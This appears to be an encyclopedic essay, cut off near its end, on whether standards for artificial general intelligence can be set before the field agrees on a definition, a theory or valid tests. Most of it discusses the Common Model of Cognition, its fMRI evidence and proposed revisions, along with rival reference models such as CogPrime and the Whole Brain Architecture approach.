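# Whether technical standards for artificial general intelligence can be set before its foundations are settled

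## What a technical standard is and which foundations it could need

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with intelligence as broad as a human's. A technical standard is a written specification of terms, parts, interfaces, tests or requirements that separate groups can follow. Researchers, companies and standards bodies have proposed several kinds of standard for AGI, but they have not agreed on a more detailed definition of it, a theory of how it would work or a test for recognising it. Some of them think a standard written in these conditions can still be useful, while others think it would do harm. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because "standard" covers documents as different as a glossary and a helmet test, and "foundations" can mean at least three different things.

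### Five kinds of standard

A 2004 guide by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) formally defines a standard as a document that people agree on by consensus, that a recognised body approves, and that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopts this definition in *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024). The definition does not require a finished science. The IEC's online vocabulary, Electropedia, comes closest to requiring one in its entry *standard* (2013), which adds a note to the same definition that standards should rest on "the consolidated results of science, technology and experience". The note is advice to the people who write standards, and a document that ignores it can still be a standard. Some of the proposals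 for AGI do not meet the formal definition because no recognised body has approved them. They are standards only in the looser sense of a specification that separate groups share.

*Types of standards*, by the Croatian standards body HZN, lists eight types, ranging from terminology to services. For AGI, five kinds are enough, and they require very different amounts of agreement.

A terminology standard fixes what words mean. ISO and the IEC published one for AI in 2022, and NIST wants further work on newer terms such as "red-teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults). Users of a terminology standard have to agree only on usage, which they can do even if the thing a term names does not exist.

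A reference model is an abstract description of the parts of a kind of system and how they relate, which engineers use to compare real systems. The classic example in computing is the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) model, which ISO published in 1984. It splits communication between computers into seven layers, from the physical medium at the bottom to the application at the top, so that teams in different countries could write standards for different layers at the same time. *Basic Reference Model of Open Systems Interconnection for Information Processing Systems* (1987), the Bureau of Indian Standards' reprint of the text, warns that real systems need not have the structure that the model describes. Only their outward behaviour matters. The users of a reference model therefore have to agree on how to divide a system into parts, which takes much more than agreeing on words, but they can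 build the parts as they like.

An interface standard covers the points where two products meet, like a plug and a socket. NIST uses fire hydrants to explain standards to the public. A hose that does not fit the hydrant is useless, even to firefighters who understand water well. Users have to agree on how the products connect, but they can disagree about everything else. AI has needed fewer of these standards than telecommunications. NIST pointed out in 2024 that AI systems often work without any common interface, and that AI standards have therefore tended to trail the technology.

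A measurement or test standard is an agreement about procedure. IEEE's *Standards Categories*, an overview from the engineers' professional association, lists what it must specify, including the apparatus, the preparation of the specimen, the surrounding conditions, what to record and how to express the result. Without that agreement, two laboratories that test the same product cannot compare their findings. NIST's *Documentary Standards* gives the example of testing the hardness of composite materials in sports equipment. The usual counterpart in AI is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Agreement on tasks and scoring is enough to make two scores comparable, but not to establish what they mean.

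A safety requirement sets a level that a product has to reach. The US National Institute of Justice has worked with NIST on minimum performance standards for police equipment such as ballistic helmets. Users of these standards need a test with a set bullet speed and distance, and a judgement about how much danger to accept. The *US/TAG Glossary*, from the trade association WMIA, defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", and a laboratory test cannot determine which risks are unacceptable.

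Conformance means meeting a standard's requirements in a way that someone else can check. The question of conformance arises for all five kinds of standard. A helmet maker can send a helmet to a laboratory and get a result. Nobody can get a certificate that a computer network conforms to the seven layers of OSI, because the model excludes that use. The Standards Council of Canada's *CAN/CSA-ISO/IEC-7498-1-95 (R2013)*, the Canadian adoption of the later edition, keeps the statement that the model is not a basis for appraising the conformance of real implementations. NIST adds that assessors cannot check conformance until somebody has defined the practice they are to check, so it helps to think about checking while writing a standard.

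### Where the term AGI comes from

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about how self-replicating manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an arms race. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), quotes his definition. He meant AI that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and be usable for almost any job that would otherwise need a human mind.

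The phrase spread from a book on attempts to build broadly capable AI, which the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing in the early 2000s under the working title "Real AI". In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel explained that he thought this title too provocative, since narrow AI is real too. He emailed friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?* Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so", but Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date it to 2001. Goertzel heard about Gubrud's paper only some years later.

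In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says the term appealed to researchers who felt that their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess and who wanted to return to its old goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a put-down of everyone else. Neither purpose called for a precise definition, and the definitions that people did write down differ. The one in Goertzel and Pennachin's book requires "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", along with the ability to solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones, but doesn't use humans as a benchmark. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically ...". A machine with no self-understanding could meet OpenAI's definition but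 not the book's, while a machine with modest but flexible abilities might meet only the book's.

Goertzel himself writes that no real system is ever totally general and that nobody has a clear idea what "intelligence" means outside abstract mathematics. Legg and a co-author collected more than 70 definitions of it. Some psychologists go further, including Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, who told Scientific American, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview by the engineers' association IEEE, lists open disputes, including whether AGI needs a body, whether it has to learn from as few examples as people do, and whether replacing paid work is the right criterion. As a result, companies that had to argue about real systems in 2026 still had no agreed test for whether a given system was AGI.

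### Three meanings of "foundations"

People who complain that AGI has no foundations may mean that it has no definition, so nobody can say what would count as AGI. The disputes just described are about this lack of a definition.

The complaint may instead be about a theory of mechanism, an account of what parts a general intelligence needs and how they interact. Cognitive scientists have tried to write such accounts as cognitive architectures. A cognitive architecture is a hypothesis, usually implemented in software, about the fixed structure of a mind, such as which kinds of memory it has and how it chooses its next step. Soar and ACT-R are two well-known examples, and the Standard Model of the Mind, a reference model from 2017, builds on such work.

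The remaining foundation that could be missing is evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Lane (2025), in *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards*, uses the example of bias. A standard may define one measure of bias for all sectors, but hiring software involves human factors of its own, so somebody has to investigate separately whether the measure captures bias there. Burnell and colleagues warn that a set of tasks meant to test an AI system's reasoning may fail to isolate reasoning, or that the answers may already have been in the system's training data. Mitchell similarly objects to giving bar exams to language models, because a machine that passes may be unable to do other things a lawyer does, whereas a person with the same score probably can.

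These three foundations are partly independent. Burnell and colleagues propose to assess what a system can do and deliberately stay neutral on how it does it, so they need no theory of mechanism. ACT-R is a detailed theory of human thought but contains no definition of AGI. Validity is less independent, because nobody can show that a test measures general intelligence without at least a rough idea of what general intelligence is.

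People can use some technical standards without understanding the theory behind them. A factory can make electrical plugs from a drawing with the right dimensions, and neither the factory nor the person who uses the plug needs a theory of electricity. Whoever chose the thickness of the pins had to know something about current and heat, but the drawing now incorporates that knowledge. By contrast, two laboratories that adopt a standard test of intelligence could agree on every question, the time limit and the marking, and produce identical scores for the same machine, yet one might read the score as intelligence and the other as a good memory for old exam papers. To use the test as a measure of intelligence, they need some shared view of what it tests.

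Different kinds of standard depend on different foundations. Interface standards depend on them least. A terminology standard for AGI is an attempt to define it, and can do without the other two foundations, mechanism and validity. A reference model of a general mind requires a position on mechanism, at least on what the parts are. Benchmarks depend on validity, which in turn depends on a definition. Safety requirements inherit any flaws in their tests and also require a judgement about risk.

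NIST found a similar unevenness when it ranked topics for standards in AI generally, partly by how mature the science was. It put terminology and testing methods, including ways of demonstrating construct validity, in the top group, "urgently needed and ready for standardization". Agreed test datasets went one group lower, because people first have to agree on what to test and how. Techniques for explaining why an AI system behaved as it did came lower still. The ranking was a qualitative judgement, and it was not about AGI, where the case for calling terminology ready is much weaker. But it shows a standards body judging readiness topic by topic rather than for the whole field. Consistent with this unevenness, only 3 of the 28 projects that the main international committee on AI standards had published as of June 2024 were about measurement, by NIST's count. Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts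 (2025) reissued the plan containing the ranking in April 2025 with only minor editorial changes.

### Two positions on timing

One position is that a standard for AGI written now would lock in an unproven picture of intelligence and steer people away from better ones. Standards experts often raise the general form of this worry. MITRE (2023), a US non-profit research organisation, told the government that premature standards can limit the search for alternatives. Jayne Morrow, a NIST adviser, described the problem to the American Institute of Physics' news service as trying to standardise "before you really know what you can achieve".

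The other position is that a provisional standard lets groups compare their systems, divide the work and find errors in the standard. On this view, waiting also has drawbacks. MITRE warned in the same submission that late standards can lead to fragmentation, and NIST warned that by then the dominant companies may have built too much of their own to change.

To weigh a particular standard against these positions, one has to know what it standardised, since the failure of a benchmark is little evidence about glossaries. One also has to know what agreement it relied on, including who agreed and whether they agreed about words, structure or only a procedure. Finally, one has to know whether anyone outside the original group could check conformance. If nobody could, people may have claimed to follow the standard while doing quite different things, and its wide adoption would prove little.

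The last question is whether its authors can revise the standard, because a mistake they can correct does much less harm than one that others have built on permanently. The 1984 text of the OSI model, for example, mistakenly assumed that two systems must open a connection before any data can pass between them, although its authors knew of many systems that worked differently. They published it with a note that an addendum on connectionless transmission was in preparation. Ten years later ISO replaced the whole edition with *Information technology — Open Systems Interconnection — Basic Reference Model* (1994).

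## The Standard Model of the Mind: a reference model built from consensus

In 2013 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) hosted a symposium on integrated cognition, the study of how memory, perception, reasoning and other abilities combine into a whole mind. Paul Rosenbloom of the University of Southern California (USC) and Christian Lebiere of Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) organised it. In a closing talk, Lebiere listed a few features that he thought a humanlike mind should have, and suggested treating them as the start of a "standard model of the mind", like the one in particle physics. The participants agreed with the list, although they came from AI, AGI research, cognitive science, neuroscience and robotics, and worked on a wide range of cognitive architectures. In his memoir, *In Search of Insight*, Rosenbloom (2025) recalls that this response "frankly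 shocked us".

In 2017 the two organisers and John Laird of the University of Michigan, who had taken part in the symposium, published a fuller version as *A Standard Model of the Mind*. Lebiere represented the ACT-R architecture, Laird represented Soar, and Rosenbloom represented a newer one called Sigma. They drafted the model mainly by looking for what the three architectures had in common. By 2018 researchers were calling it the Common Model of Cognition, which is now its usual name.

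### Which minds the model covers

The model covers humanlike minds. According to *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025), these include human minds and artificial ones that think similarly enough for researchers to model both by comparable means. Rosenbloom accepts that there may be several quite different ways to reach or exceed human-level intelligence, and he doubts that one model could cover them all. A machine could therefore meet OpenAI's definition of AGI and still fall outside the model. A small ACT-R program that reproduces the mistakes people make when they memorise lists would fall inside it, although nobody would call that program an AGI. The model is a partial theory of how one family of minds works, and it neither defines AGI nor provides a test for it.

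The model is also deliberately incomplete. Its authors include a feature only where they see a consensus that humanlike minds need it, and they do not claim that the features together are enough to produce a mind. Popular accounts can omit this qualification. A picture caption in the three authors' own article on Social Science Space presents the model as "a blueprint for true artificial intelligence". A blueprint is supposed to be enough to build from, and nobody has shown that the Common Model is enough to build a mind.

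### Five parts and a cycle

At the centre of the model is working memory, a short-term store for the mind's current goals and its picture of the situation. It connects to two long-term memories, a procedural one for skills and a declarative one for facts, and to modules for perception and motor control. The parts communicate through working memory, except for a direct link from perception to motor control. Each module has its own section of working memory, called a buffer, where it receives requests and leaves results.

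The memories contain symbols with numbers attached. A symbol structure might represent the fact that Paris is the capital of France, and the numbers, called quantitative metadata, might record how recently the mind used the fact or how probable it is. These numbers affect which memory the mind retrieves when several fit a request. For skills, a number can represent how useful an action has been.

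The model also includes sixteen assumptions about how its parts work. One is that the modules run in parallel and each does many things at once, but behaviour is sequential. In each cycle, procedural memory compares its rules with the contents of working memory and selects a single action, which changes working memory. A cycle takes about 50 milliseconds in humans. Another assumption is that planning and other complex behaviour come from long sequences of cycles, without a separate planning module.

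In the model, learning happens gradually, as a side effect of doing things, and takes three forms. Reinforcement learning adjusts the values of actions according to their results, procedural compilation merges a series of steps into a single quicker step, and declarative learning adds facts and updates their metadata.

*A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-armed robot that has to put leftovers from a counter into a refrigerator. Suppose one of the leftovers is a bowl of rice, which belongs on the top shelf. At first, working memory contains the goal and the sight of the bowl and the closed refrigerator door. Two rules fit this situation, one for picking up the bowl and one for opening the door. The rule for opening the door has the higher learned value because the robot cannot open a door when its only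 hand is full. Procedural memory selects this rule and puts a command in the motor buffer.

During the next cycle the arm is still moving, but the other modules keep working. A different rule fits, and it places a request for where rice goes in the declarative memory buffer. By a later cycle, "top shelf" has arrived in that buffer, and perception has added the open door to working memory. The rule for picking up the bowl now has the highest value. Further cycles put the bowl on the shelf and close the door. The robot doesn't need a plan for the whole job, because each step responds to whatever is in working memory at that moment. If the job goes well, the rules involved gain value, and the robot may need fewer cycles next time.

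### How far the three architectures agree

ACT-R is mainly a theory of human thinking. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026), a review that compares ten older architectures with modern AI agents, summarises how it runs. The contents of its buffers set off a competition between rules, and a learned value called utility helps decide which rule wins. Each memory has an activation level that determines how long ACT-R takes to retrieve it, so researchers can compare the program's timing with that of people.

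Soar is more of an engineering project. Laird, Rosenbloom and Allen Newell developed it at CMU in the 1980s, and users later built simulated pilots for military exercises with it. When Soar cannot choose its next step, it sets up a smaller problem, called a substate, to work out the choice. It then stores the answer as a new rule so it doesn't have to repeat the search, a process called chunking. Rosenbloom began Sigma decades later. It replaces Soar's rules with a factor graph, a network for calculating with probabilities, and uses this one mechanism for memory, reasoning and parts of perception.

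The 2017 article compares the architectures in a table, assumption by assumption. The table includes both early-1990s and later versions of ACT-R and Soar. The later versions agree with the model, and so with each other, more than the early ones do, which the authors call convergence. Early versions of Soar, for example, had a single long-term memory, made of rules. They could learn facts with it only by interrupting whatever else they were doing, so Laird eventually added separate memories for facts and for past events. The change brought Soar closer to ACT-R, which already separated skills from facts.

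Sigma, one of the three architectures behind the model, fits it less well. It partly disagrees with the model in three cells of the table and has gaps elsewhere. Rosenbloom explains that the disagreements are mostly about what belongs to the fixed architecture and what appears only after someone adds knowledge to it. For instance, Sigma can behave as if it had separate memories for skills and facts, but both come from the same general memory. Sigma also cannot yet learn new rules from experience, a kind of learning that the model treats as necessary. Rosenbloom tried for years to give it a form of chunking and failed.

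The authors' backgrounds further weaken the case for convergence. All three earned doctorates in computer science at CMU, where Newell supervised Laird and Rosenbloom, and John Anderson, who created ACT-R, supervised Lebiere. Sigma grew out of early Soar. Rosenbloom writes that agreement among these people and architectures should "not be that surprising". Agreement among researchers with shared training is weaker evidence than agreement among researchers who trained independently. Bello and Bringsjord go further in their objections and want proof of convergence.

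A survey that Rosenbloom cites covered 84 architectures, 49 of which were still in active development. By his count, researchers have mapped more than a dozen architectures onto the model or described them as examples of it. This shows that people outside the original group can use the model's vocabulary. It is weaker evidence that other groups reached the same structure independently, because a researcher who sets out to describe a system in the model's terms will probably find a way.

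### The authors' case for an early standard

The USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *2017 Symposium* (2017), an invitation to a follow-up meeting, explains why a standard model would be useful before the science is settled. Most work on whole minds had gone into building separate systems, and their developers had few ways to exchange results. With a shared baseline, a group could focus on where its approach differs from the model instead of explaining an entire architecture from the beginning.

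The baseline would also be a common vocabulary. Rosenbloom calls it an "interlingua", a language into which people can translate all the others. Comparing 49 active architectures with each other would take 1,176 comparisons, but describing each in terms of one model would take only 49 descriptions. The saving depends on the model's terms being precise enough that the same words refer to the same thing in every description.

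The organisers also hoped that the model would provide a framework for sharing data with which to evaluate it and its rivals. That could lead to shared tests, and the model would also give psychologists and neuroscientists ideas for new experiments. Gaps in the model would be useful too because, according to the invitation, they often show where researchers still need to reach a consensus. For example, the 2017 model left out emotion, although nobody had concluded that humanlike minds do without it.

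Particle physicists assume their standard model is consistent but know it is incomplete, and they use it as a reference point while trying to extend it and break it. The organisers wanted researchers to treat the Standard Model of the Mind the same way. They expected other researchers to disagree with parts of it and hoped this would lead to "efforts to either disprove or improve parts of it". They also ruled out, at least for the foreseeable future, a single implementation that everyone would have to follow.

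But the Common Model is harder to test than the standard model in physics, which yields numerical predictions that a careful measurement can contradict. The Common Model leaves out mechanisms. For instance, it requires that metadata influence which memory is retrieved but gives no formula for how, so very different results would be compatible with that requirement. The figure of 50 milliseconds is unusually definite for the model, though it is also approximate.

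The model is voluntary, so it does not lock anyone in the way a compulsory standard could. But it can cause the same harm less visibly if people start using it as a default. Wapstra, Ketola and colleagues (2022), in *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI*, studied brain connections in people with Parkinson's disease and used the Common Model as their map of the brain's network. They chose a map in advance because the estimated strength of any one connection depends on the network around it. If the map is wrong in some important way, the estimates may be wrong too, and a reader interested in Parkinson's disease would have little reason to suspect that a dispute about cognitive architectures affects the results.

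### Testing the model against brain scans

If the model describes humanlike minds, it should also describe human minds, and brain activity should show some sign of the model. Andrea Stocco of the University of Washington and colleagues tested this in 2021. Laird and Lebiere were among the co-authors, so the test was not independent.

The data came from the Human Connectome Project, a large collection of brain scans of healthy young adults. The team used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans of about 200 people, which track brain activity through changes in blood flow. *The Role of The Basal Ganglia in the Human Cognitive Architecture* (Sibert, Hake and colleagues, 2021), which used the same collection, describes the six sets of tasks. Participants looked at frightened and angry faces, made choices that won or lost, answered questions about stories and arithmetic, worked out rules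 in patterns, watched shapes that seemed to interact socially, and did a working-memory exercise.

The researchers assigned each part of the model to a region of the brain. Working memory became the prefrontal cortex, procedural memory the basal ganglia (a group of structures deep in the brain), and long-term memory for facts the area around the hippocampus. Perception and action became the sensory and motor areas. The researchers then used a technique called dynamic causal modelling, which in its simplest form describes brain activity with the equation

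dy/dt = Ay + Cx

Here y is the activity in the five regions, x is outside events such as the appearance of a picture, and C describes how those events drive each region. The matrix A contains the connection strengths between regions. A theory about the brain's wiring specifies which entries in A may differ from zero. A computer then finds the strengths that best reproduce the scans, and the researchers compare how well the different wirings do so.

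*The Structured Mind at Rest* (Sibert, Hake and Stocco, 2022) describes six rival models tested against the Common Model. In three of them, brain regions communicate only through a single hub, which is the prefrontal cortex, the basal ganglia or the temporal lobe, depending on the model. The other three are hierarchies in which signals pass upwards from perception to action, with the basal ganglia at a different point in each sequence.

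*Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2026) quotes the 2021 team's finding that the Common Model "vastly outperforms all other architectures". The model had also outperformed two alternatives on data from four tasks in an earlier, smaller trial, reported in *Empirical Evidence from Neuroimaging Data for a Standard Model of the Mind*.

In the 2022 follow-up, Sibert, Hake and Stocco used existing recordings of 168 people from the same project, who were lying at rest with no task. The Common Model again fitted best. Its Bayes factor against every rival, which is the ratio of the probabilities that the two models give to the observed data, was above 10^250. Statisticians often call anything above 150 very strong evidence. The number is so large partly because the method assumes that everyone has the same architecture and multiplies together the evidence from all the participants.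 An average advantage of about 31 to 1 per person is enough to produce it. When the team allowed for different people fitting different architectures, as the 2021 study had, the Common Model's lead was smaller but still clear, with a 96.4% probability that it was the most likely fit for a person in the sample.

This result is evidence only about how the components are connected. All seven models have the same five components, so the comparison could not show that the mind has six, or that two of the five are really one, as in Sigma. The closest rival, the one with the prefrontal cortex as its hub, differs from the Common Model only in lacking the direct link from perception to action. The comparison provides no evidence on whether memories consist of symbols with metadata, whether people select one action at a time, or how they learn. Sibert and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 article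 that theirs is only the best of the models "tested so far", that perception in their analysis meant only vision, and that they left out large parts of the brain, including networks involved in attention.

*Inferring a Cognitive Architecture from Multi-Task Neuroimaging Data* (Hake, Sibert and Stocco, 2022) used a statistical method to infer the connections between regions without starting from a wiring diagram. The resulting network resembled the Common Model more than any of its rivals. This partly answers the complaint that the competitors were hand-picked, although the regions were still the ones that match the model's five parts. But the 2021 study of the basal ganglia by Sibert and colleagues showed that the model's wiring could be improved. It compared versions in which the basal ganglia act directly on the prefrontal cortex, control how strongly other regions influence it, or do both.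 The version with both effects did best in all six sets of tasks.

The method may also be reaching its limits. *Opportunities and Challenges in Applying Generative Methods* warns that researchers will need different techniques as the model gains more modules and connections. Even a perfect result would be about the human brain, so it could not show that an AI system needs the same structure to be intelligent.

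Later authors do not always repeat these limits. *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026), a paper on using language models to translate programs for the two architectures, introduces the Common Model as "validated by large-scale neuroscience data". That is a generous summary of the evidence for the wiring, and most of the sixteen assumptions have had no such validation.

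### Revising the model

The 2017 version dealt with routine thinking and skilled performance but barely covered metacognition, which is thinking about one's own thinking, as when a student notices that she keeps confusing two words and decides to look them up. In 2025 Laird, Lebiere, Rosenbloom and Stocco proposed adding metacognition to the model. Some architectures, including MIDCA and Clarion, use special modules to supervise ordinary cognition. In the proposal, the same modules and the same cycle handle both kinds of thinking, and the only difference is that in metacognition, working memory contains information about the mind itself.

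This requires three additions. The first is a record in working memory of how each module is doing, such as whether a memory search failed or how certain its result is. In one of the proposal's examples, an agent playing the word game Wordle thinks of "tripe". The record shows that the word is uncommon yet very familiar. The agent concludes that "tripe" was probably the answer to an earlier game and drops it.

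The robot storing leftovers needs the other two additions. It has been closing the refrigerator after each item and reopening it for the next, and its instructor tells it to do better. With an episodic memory, which records past events in order, the robot can review what it did and notice the repetition. It then imagines having just stored one item while others are still on the counter, and learns not to close the door in that situation. To do this safely, it needs the third addition, the ability to represent imaginary situations in working memory without mistaking them for real ones.

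The three source architectures do not all have these features, as Laird and colleagues report:

| Proposed addition | ACT-R | Sigma | Soar |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the perception, motor and memory modules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State of procedural memory | No | Yes | Yes |
| State of working memory | No | Something similar | No |
| Built-in way to keep imagined situations apart | No, programmers use conventions | Yes, substates | Yes, substates |
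| Separate episodic memory | No, partial functions only | No, partial functions only | Yes |

The original rule was to include only what researchers already agreed on. Most of these additions would not qualify yet, since only one or two of the three architectures have them, and MIDCA and Clarion use the rival design. The proposal is therefore more an argument for a new consensus than a record of an existing one. It is normal for a reference model to develop this way, but a feature's presence in a future version may be weaker evidence of agreement than it was in 2017.

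Rosenbloom and Laird, in *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion*, propose adding two linked modules, one for emotion and one for assessing the mind's own state, with connections to all the existing parts. The metacognition proposal adds no new modules, though it describes the two approaches as compatible. Both proposals show that the model's founders are willing to change it. Getting rival groups to agree on changes is harder, and Lebiere (2025), in *Special Issue on the Exploration of Cognitive Architectures*, describes attempts to unify the frameworks of separate communities as "riven with social, technical and scientific difficulties".

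### Language-model agents and the problem of conformance

Since the Standard Model appeared, most AI work has moved to large language models and agents built around them. In these agents, ordinary software gives a language model memory, tools and a way to act in steps. Their designers have borrowed from cognitive architectures. CoALA, a 2023 framework, sorts language agents by their types of memory and the actions they can take, such as retrieving a memory. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) points out that CoALA organises existing work but leaves open how to build such an agent. A reference model has the same limitation.

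Fan and Lan examined this borrowing by comparing the ten older architectures, including ACT-R, Soar and Sigma, with eight general systems for running language agents and 42 more specialised ones. They found that the label "memory" covered different kinds of component, such as a log of events, a searchable store or a library of skills. A searchable store and ACT-R's declarative memory can both supply a fact from the past, but in ACT-R the fact also has an activation level that affects how fast it is retrieved and whether a competing memory is retrieved instead. Fan and Lan therefore graded each resemblance on a five-level scale. The lowest level means that two systems share only an idea or a label, and the highest means that the modern system has the mechanism and also changes how it uses it based on experience.

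Fan and Lan found that modern agents already have substantial versions of many of the old mechanisms, including memory that adapts and recovery from specific failures, often without any documented influence from the older work. This gives the Common Model some support, because engineers outside the CMU tradition seem to have met the same problems and arrived at some similar solutions. The support is limited because an engineer can absorb an idea without citing its source, Fan and Lan have not had independent coders check their grades, and they compared the agents with individual architectures, not with the Common Model itself. They also report that the older designs link their mechanisms in ways that the new ones mostly do not. In Soar, for example, a failure to choose leads to a substate, and the solution found there becomes a permanent rule.

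Their work exposes a weakness in the model as a common vocabulary. A language agent with a context window, a database of facts, a library of skills and a loop that picks one action at a time could be said to have nearly every component in the diagram, but there is not yet an agreed way to decide whether it meets the sixteen assumptions. Even Rosenbloom describes ACT-R, Soar and Sigma as variant implementations of the model, although each leaves out parts of it.

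Some researchers are trying to make conformance checkable by others. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* describes a language by Romero for specifying cognitive architectures precisely. It uses the pi-calculus, a mathematical notation for processes that exchange messages. If someone writes both the Common Model and a particular architecture in such a language, a computer could help compare their structures. Somebody would still have to decide which parts an architecture may leave out, and whether a module that sends the right messages also remembers or learns in the way the model requires.

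## Other proposed reference models and how each was built

The Common Model includes only what existing architectures share. Ben Goertzel and his colleagues instead joined parts of several architectures into one diagram, and a Japanese group is working from the anatomy of the brain. Two other proposals start from lists of functions that a general intelligence would need.

### Assembling a model from existing parts

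CogPrime is Goertzel's design for an AGI. Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller (2014) recall in *A Generic Architecture of Human-Like Cognition* that they had planned to explain CogPrime by matching its parts to those in the "standard architecture diagram" of the human mind, but they ended up assembling a diagram themselves.

They took lightly modified versions of earlier diagrams, using different sources for different areas. The high-level picture of the whole mind came from CogAff, by the philosopher Aaron Sloman. Working memory and the repeating cycle of perception and action came from LIDA, by Stan Franklin's group. Motivation came from MicroPsi, which Joscha Bach based on a theory by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner. Linked hierarchies came from 4D/RCS, James Albus's design for controlling robots, and deliberate reasoning and metacognition came from CogPrime itself.

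Goertzel and Monroe's *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* describes an earlier version of the diagram as having boxes for the kinds of memory and thinking that are standard in psychology textbooks. There is therefore some consensus on which boxes to include, but less on how to connect them, because psychologists can agree that people remember past events without agreeing on how those memories affect motivation.

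This makes the diagram easy to criticise as a pastiche. Assumptions were included in the Common Model only after three architectures had been compared, but a part could be included in this diagram on the basis of just one. CogPrime is also one of the diagram's sources, so its designers built some of their own views into the model they wanted to use to explain it.

The best argument for including so much is what Goertzel calls cognitive synergy. One mental process often gets stuck because it has too many options, and another can narrow them down. For example, someone looking for a proof may face thousands of possible next steps until they remember a similar problem. Goertzel and Monroe repeat his earlier argument that ten processes may work very well together although no five of them do. A researcher could then test all 252 groups of five, find nothing promising and wrongly give up on the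 whole set. If minds are like this, the parts that everyone agrees on may do very little by themselves. But this is no reason to expect synergy between MicroPsi's motivation system and 4D/RCS's hierarchies, which their designers never meant to work together.

Suppose three teams have each built an architecture for a kitchen robot, and the robots are called Alder, Birch and Cedar. All three have a working memory and a memory for facts, but they choose their actions differently. Alder has drives that push it towards its most urgent need. Birch has a planner that works out a whole sequence of actions before the robot moves. Cedar has learned rules, each of which triggers a single action.

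| Part | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Shared-parts model | All-parts model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Memory for facts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drives | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Planner | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Learned rules | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The shared-parts model has two memories and no way to choose an action. Each of the original robots can make soup, but a robot with only the shared parts could only remember the recipe. The teams agree that a robot has to choose what to do, but the model leaves this out because they disagree about how the robot should choose.

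The all-parts model can act, but it has three ways of choosing what to do. Suppose the soup is about to boil over when the smoke alarm goes off. The drives would have the robot check the alarm, the planner would have it take the next step of the recipe, and a rule would have it turn down the heat. Somebody has to add a part that decides between them, and none of the three teams has built one. Of the ten possible pairs among the five parts, seven already work together in at least one robot. The three untried pairs are those among the drives, planner and rules, where conflict is most likely. The model also preserves mistakes. If Birch's planner was a bad idea that its team would have dropped a year later, the model still includes it as part of a mind.

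A modeller could make the shared-parts version work by describing the parts more loosely. All three robots have "some way of choosing an action", so this would count as a shared part, but an engineer would learn very little from it. *Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) points out that there is no conventional level of detail for listing the elements of a mind, and there may be little agreement on which elements to include. The number of parts that architectures share therefore depends partly on how someone words the list. A framework based on category theory, a branch of mathematics, is one attempt to make such comparisons more exact.

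Goertzel and his co-authors reduced the risk of conflict by taking different areas from different sources, but some risk remains because LIDA's cycle, MicroPsi's motivation and the hierarchies of 4D/RCS all affect what the system does next.

Their 2014 diagram takes a position on mechanism and doesn't depend on a precise definition of AGI. No independent group appears to have used it to compare systems. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes a newer software framework for which CogPrime is the "historical default" model of cognition. It compares both with a "Standard Model of (Human-Like) Mind", with separate headings for abilities such as episodic memory, reasoning and understanding other minds, but the designers of the systems involved made this comparison themselves.

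Goertzel and Monroe concede that a comprehensive model of general intelligence is "not yet at hand". They also observe that people have often built things that worked well long before anyone understood the principles. This is a better argument for building an AGI without a theory than for drawing a reference model without one, because builders can test a machine by running it but can't test a diagram that way.

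### Starting from the anatomy of the brain

The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, based in Tokyo, wants to build a humanlike AGI by connecting machine-learning modules in the way the brain connects its regions. *The whole brain architecture approach* (Yamakawa, 2021) starts from the problem that computing mechanisms can be combined in too many ways to search them all. The brain is one combination that works, so copying its general layout narrows the search. But very few people know enough about both neuroscience and software to design such a system from research papers, so the initiative divides the job. People who know the brain write a specification, called the brain reference architecture, and programmers build from it without needing to know much neuroscience.

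This approach doesn't require a detailed definition of AGI, because its target is whatever the human brain can do. But it does require a view of how the brain produces its abilities. The initiative assumes that they come from modules with well-defined functions, and that the brain's wiring shows enough about those functions to guide a design.

Yamakawa chose an intermediate level of detail for the specification. A diagram of large regions such as the hippocampus would be too vague for a programmer, and one that included the chemistry inside each neuron would be too complicated to run. The smallest unit in the specification is a "uniform circuit", a group of neurons of the same type in the same place. The initiative assumes that each group sends out one kind of information, so a programmer can treat its output as a single variable.

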